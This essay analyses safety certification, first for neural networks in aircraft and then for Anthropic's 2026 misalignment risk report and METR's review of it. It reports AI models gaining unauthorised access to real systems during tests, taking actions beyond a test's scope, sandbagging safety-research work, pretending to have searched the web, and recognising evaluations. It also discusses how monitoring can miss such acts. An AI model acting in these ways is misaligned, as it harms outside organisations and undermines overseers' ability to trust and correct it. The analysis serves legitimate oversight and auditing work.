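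The claim of perfection is useful here. Suppose tests have shown that the network gives dangerous advice in one encounter out of 10,000, and assessors put the probability that the monitor and backup contain any dangerous flaw at 0.1%. If they contain none, they catch every dangerous mistake. If they do contain one, assume the worst, that they fail in exactly the encounters where the network fails. The risk per encounter is then at most

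0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. This multiplication doesn't require independent failures, because it already assumes that a flawed backup fails at the worst possible moments.

But a flaw in the backup would be in every aircraft or in none. There is therefore a 99.9% chance that the fleet's real risk is zero, and a 0.1% chance that it is as high as one in 10,000. A regulator who sees only the average risk of one in ten million would not know that the whole fleet could face the higher one.

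The monitor must also detect danger early enough for the backup to act, without intervening too often, since a needless evasive turn is itself risky. If the monitor reads the same faulty sensor as the network, it may miss the problem. Some tasks have no simple backup. A conventional program can keep an aircraft level, but if a camera network misses an obstacle, the monitor needs another way to detect it.

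The original table is an unusually good backup for the ACAS Xu networks. Engineers have proposed a hybrid that uses the networks where their advice provably matches the table, and the table everywhere else. This saves less memory than using the networks alone, but it makes the safety argument much simpler.

A backup doesn't exempt the network from scrutiny. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA allows no reduction in assurance just because the learned part sits inside a larger system, and the FAA didn't allow one for the Collins network either. This caution is reasonable while regulators have so little experience with these designs, but it gives companies less reason to build the backups that would make the aircraft safer.

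### Whether language models could qualify

Large language models fall outside the first issue of ED-324. They learn mostly by predicting text without human labels, and developers then usually train them further with reinforcement learning. The committee's report on the gaps between reinforcement learning and the standard is not due until June 2027.

The deeper obstacle to certifying a language model is defining its operational design domain. Engineers can list the distances and speeds that ACAS Xu may meet, but not everything a pilot might type. A model may also respond very differently to similar prompts, since an ordinary rewording can turn a near-certain refusal into frequent harmful answers. Many questions have no single correct answer to test against, and the verification methods that took hours on a network of 300 units cannot verify a model with billions of weights.

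The principles of certification do not, however, exclude language models as such. A language model with frozen weights, run at temperature zero on a batch-invariant server, is as deterministic as a small neural network. Ford, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, argues that certification should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology it uses. The FAA's case-by-case approach could allow a language model in a minor advisory role.

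Testing may be practical at the lower levels. If a crew asks a Level C assistant ten questions an hour, a limit of one major failure in 100,000 hours means one in a million answers. Showing this takes three million independent trials without a major failure, which is feasible if someone can specify what crews will ask and grade the answers reliably. Meeting these two conditions is likely to take more work than running the trials.

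A monitor can help if the model's output has a fixed form. Suppose a language model turns a controller's spoken instructions into an altitude for the autopilot. Conventional software can reject altitudes that are too low or that would lead towards another aircraft. If the controller says 35,000 feet and the model outputs 33,000, the software will accept the wrong altitude if both are safe, but the pilot can catch the mistake when reading the instruction back.

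EASA is already considering systems other than small networks. EASA (2026) released new draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and covers advanced automation, in which the person in charge may be remote or absent. Its September conference included a session on language model research. One system shown there, FOR-DEC AI, helps a crew organise information and compare options in the cockpit, and its maker stresses that the pilot still decides.

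No conventional program can check free-form advice about whether to divert to another airport, so the pilot has to act as the monitor. A safety argument for a system that gives such advice therefore depends on how often a busy crew would notice a plausible but wrong answer. Simulator trials could measure this, and a developer would need the result before claiming the pilot as a safeguard.

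## Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk is low, and METR's review

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, as of 15 July 2026. Anthropic has no track record to support this rating comparable to the decades of flights behind aircraft regulation or Waymo's 271 million miles, because no such catastrophe has happened and nobody can wait for one. In October, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tended to agree with the rating but found the argument for it inadequate.

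The report calls a model's computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for the model. The catastrophe it considers is one in which a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with systems or decisions and so makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. The claim mainly concerns Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

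### The steps of the argument

Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents, and adds it up over different kinds of misalignment. Each kind contributes

P · H · U

where P is the probability that it exists, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Some misalignment is already known. The unknown part may be pervasive, meaning that it shows up across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss.

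| Misalignment | Probability (P) | Harm if present (H) | Share not prevented (U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High (observed) | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, rated together with H | Low, rated together with P | Low |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this decomposition an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the argument depends entirely on the ratings.

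For known misalignment, Anthropic argues that the bad behaviour it has seen came from models trying too hard to complete a task, and that none of it was catastrophic. Anthropic gives four kinds of evidence against pervasive misalignment. Earlier models with similar training did not turn out to be pervasively misaligned. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Anthropic also thinks it somewhat unlikely that training made these particular models pervasively misaligned, and it expects that its alignment assessment, a large set of tests and reviews of the model's behaviour, would have found such misalignment. Anthropic makes a similar but weaker argument about context-dependent misalignment, and says it is less confident in that case.

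Four pieces of evidence are much stronger together if they are independent. Suppose each is three times as likely to look reassuring when a model is sound as when it is pervasively misaligned. Someone who starts at even odds, sees four reassuring results and treats them as independent ends with odds of 81 to 1 that the model is sound, or a 1.2% chance of misalignment. If all four would always give the same result, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance is 25%.

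Anthropic's claims partly depend on one another, because most of them assume that a misaligned model would reveal its misalignment. Anthropic defends this assumption in its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the company's oversight. Its evidence is that in tests the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at disguising what they did. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now. But a model with strong covert abilities could also hide them in the tests, and Anthropic concedes that the models may be better at this than it believes, and that many of its other claims would then fail.

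The argument about safeguards is that a model would probably have to try several times to cause a catastrophe from inside Anthropic. Many of these attempts would happen where the company monitors its models, and it would need to catch only one. If a model makes ten attempts and the monitoring has an independent 30% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the monitoring cannot recognise this kind of action at all, the chance of catching at least one drops to 78%, and no number of further attempts can raise it above 80%.

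Anthropic also lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for future models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. It claims that this list is sufficient and that the risk from everything else is therefore low. This is a claim about ontological uncertainty, and evidence about the eight pathways cannot support it. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out eight dangers is good evidence about the others only if the eight are a fair sample, and these were simply the dangers that Anthropic had thought of and prepared for.

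The last claim is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The overall risk is the sum of the individual risks, so it cannot be rated lower than the highest of them. Mowshowitz points out that this claim alone would keep the overall rating from being "very low".

### Incidents that nobody noticed

The rating had been "very low" in February. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised it because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

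The office of US Representative Casar wrote in a letter that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August.

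The delay doesn't refute the argument about safeguards, because these were test logs and that argument is mostly about Anthropic's everyday use of its models. But the delay is evidence about how quickly Anthropic notices something it isn't looking for, which matters because the argument relies on catching at least one attempt.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal sources. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring, but finding all four known incidents is weak evidence that the search works, partly because its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. Also, a search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four 5% of the time, so the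 95% lower bound on this search's detection rate is 47%.

### What METR concluded

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment. METR's best guess is that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and are not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

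METR can accept Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting the argument for it because its own agreement comes from what it knows about capabilities. The argument itself may add little to what a reader already believed. Suppose a reader starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and Anthropic's methods would lead it to report low risk 99% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. A report of low risk then reduces the reader's suspicion only to 7.3%. If the methods led to that report just 5% of the time when the risk was high, the suspicion would fall to 0.6%. METR's doubt about detection is therefore more serious than a complaint about missing detail.

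An argument that risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited has to be made again for each stronger model. It also requires an upper limit on what the model can do, and such limits are becoming hard to establish. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did too well for the tasks to establish one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had described the same difficulty. METR's review of Anthropic's claim appeared 14 weeks after the date its conclusion applies to.

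The review also relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and its three authors describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Anthropic has since changed the terms. Akinai (2026) reports in the Japanese newspaper Nihon Jiji Shimbun that from October six METR staff have nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis.

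METR had reviewed Anthropic's claims before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that another part of the February report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its "very low" rating. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that this risk was low for the July models, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

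### Which doubts more runs would settle

In a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10% to 36%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. About 1,600 runs would narrow the interval to two percentage points on either side.

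Those extra runs would not show how often the model does such things elsewhere, because the apparent rate depends heavily on which runs are included in the total.

| Where | Incidents | Runs or transcripts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's test | 9 | 43 | 1 in 5 |
| Anthropic's first search | 3 | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 4 | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since they cover different models and AISI counted any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders. But the rates could differ this much even with identical definitions, because in most of the 481 million transcripts the model had little opportunity to break into anything. Forecasting behaviour in a new use requires the rate under the conditions of that use, and a larger denominator does not make a row more useful for this.

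Whether a model suspects it is being tested is one of the conditions that can differ between testing and real use. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, this is a distribution shift, and it is awkward for testers because it is caused by the same cues that reveal the test.

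Let r₁ be the rate of misbehaviour when the model suspects a test and r₀ the rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

0.96 · r₁ + 0.04 · r₀.

If 1,000 runs produce no misbehaviour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on this average. But the model was unsuspecting in only about 40 of them, so the upper bound on r₀ is 7.2%. To lower that bound to 0.1%, a tester would need 3,000 unsuspecting runs, or 75,000 runs in total. This is Young's result about rare conditions, with η = 4%.

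Even 75,000 runs would help only if the 4% in which the model voices no suspicion of a test resemble ordinary use. Those runs may involve unusual tasks, or the model may have had a suspicion and not mentioned it. The test results could still carry over, since a model can consider that something might be a test without believing it, and if it behaves the same either way, r₁ equals r₀. Mowshowitz replies that the two rates are least likely to be equal in a dangerously misaligned model, which is the kind the tests are meant to detect.

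Mythos 5.2 is newer than the models in the risk report. But METR (2026) had already worried in its March review that test awareness weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. Anthropic lists test awareness among the limitations of its August argument, though it thinks this only partially undermines the assessment.

A model can also mistake a real system for a simulation. Casar's letter quotes Anthropic's account of an incident in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing some software would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Encountering thousands of simulations in training may lead a model to make this mistake. More realistic tests would not prevent it and could make it more common.

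### The same work described as safety research

A model's behaviour can depend on the stated purpose of its work, even without any suspicion of a test. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) gave its model GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks and varied the stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI links the lower rate to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work but has not found the exact cause.

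Repetition could remove this noise. If the items are independent, about 490 under each framing give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The hard part was thinking to compare the two framings. A developer who had measured the model only on capabilities work, however precisely, would have predicted 16% for the safety work, an error of more than half the true figure.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. This weakens any argument that relies on how a model's predecessors behaved, including Anthropic's argument that pervasive misalignment is unlikely because earlier Claude models didn't have it. One change between two OpenAI models doesn't show that Claude models change in the same way, and a six-point gap in coding performance is far less serious than a catastrophe. But doing worse work on safety research is the first of Anthropic's eight pathways, and OpenAI's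 result shows that this behaviour can appear from one model to the next.

### Evidence from real conversations

Developers can make tests less artificial by using real conversations. In *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed, cut off the last answer and had a newer model write a replacement. Graders then estimated how often the new answers contained various kinds of misbehaviour. The method also revealed a problem nobody had set out to test for, which was that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something.

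For common misbehaviour in chat, this closes most of the gap. The prompts have the mix of topics, typing errors and half-finished thoughts that test writers find hard to imitate, and they give a model few signs that it is being tested. The remaining gap comes mainly from changes in use over time, since people use a new model for things they didn't ask of the old one.

The gap stays wide for rare events. If a million replayed answers contain no serious misbehaviour, the rate is below three in a million at 95% confidence, which still allows for nearly 3,000 cases in every billion answers. Developers could extrapolate from the replayed answers to rarer events, but the estimate would then depend on the assumptions behind the extrapolation.

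Agent sessions are harder to replay than chatbot conversations. A new model's first command may differ from the old model's, and the recorded session doesn't contain the computer's response to the new command. Somebody has to simulate that response, and a poor simulation can bring the suspicion back.

Chat traffic is also the wrong evidence for most of Anthropic's claim. The company considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from outside customers' use than from its own, because inside the company the models work on its code, research and future models. The relevant evidence would come from replaying internal sessions and sorting them by how much access the model had. Waymo's crash comparison accounts for location in roughly this way. An AI company could do the same for access, but the data would be highly confidential and would still contain no catastrophes to count.

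### Whether "low" can be checked

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, regard a claim that an AI system is safe as a claim to fallible knowledge, meaning that the developer can have good grounds for it and still be wrong. On this view, Anthropic can call the risk low without ruling out every way its models could be misaligned, but it must give its grounds and revise the claim if something undermines them. Kaas and Habli borrow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation, under which a speaker should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

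Anthropic's report does rather well on the first of these. It discloses embarrassing facts, lists ways the argument could fail, and includes Claude's critical review of the risk assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. Anthropic changed this to "low" in August 2026, as one would expect if the claim responds to evidence.

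The ratings are much less clear. A reader can't tell whether "low" means one chance in 100 or one in 10,000, or over what period. Words also can't be multiplied, so if P is "low" and U is "somewhat low", somebody at Anthropic has to judge whether their product is "low" or "very low".

Giving numbers would at least make the judgement clear. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's separate claims pointed to "very low" risk, but it settled on "low" because of increased uncertainty. It can be sound to raise a risk rating for this reason, even though the size of a risk is different from confidence in the estimate. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the risk is one in 10,000 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The expected risk is then about one in 900, eleven times the figure it considers most likely, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the main estimate is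 wrong. For a rating like this, reducing the 10% matters far more than refining the one in 10,000.

Even if Anthropic put a number on the risk, it would be nearly impossible to check against events. If "low" means a 1% risk per year, a year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99%, compared with 90% if the true risk is 10%. An uneventful year therefore shifts the odds toward the 1% estimate by a factor of only 1.1. It would take about 31 such years to shift them by a factor of 20, and Anthropic's best model will have changed many times by then.

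The steps of the argument are easier to check than its conclusion. The claim that the monitoring detects at least 95% of planted sabotage attempts is either true or false, and so is the claim that a model has reached a measured level of capability at which the company has committed to act. But Anthropic can change its thresholds, and it reworded two of them in the August report. METR's finding that the July models may have crossed an early warning threshold also shows that people with the same data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed.

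### What an outside auditor could verify

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards are issued.

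Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing, because companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra is right about the overall risk rating, since an auditor asked to confirm that the risk is "low" could only add a second opinion, as METR did.

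Auditors are better placed to confirm facts, some of which matter a great deal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the same risk report. Filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An auditor with access to the servers could have found this quickly, without any theory of AI risk. Auditors could check in the same way whether a company tested the model it deployed, how many runs it made and how many it left out, and whether its monitoring covers the systems it is supposed to cover.

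The public would still have to take much of this on trust. METR saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could state its conclusions freely. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

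An auditor could also measure how often Anthropic would notice a serious problem, an ability that the company's argument relies on and METR doubts. Reading random transcripts would reveal too little. If an auditor read 3,000 of the 481 million and found no incident, up to 0.1% of the rest, or about 480,000, could still contain one. It would be far more efficient to insert staged break-ins or acts of sabotage into the logs without telling the monitoring team, and count how many the team finds. If it finds all of 59, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 95%, compared with 47% from the four real incidents. This figure applies only to the kinds of incident that were planted, so someone outside the company who doesn't know what its monitors look for should choose them.
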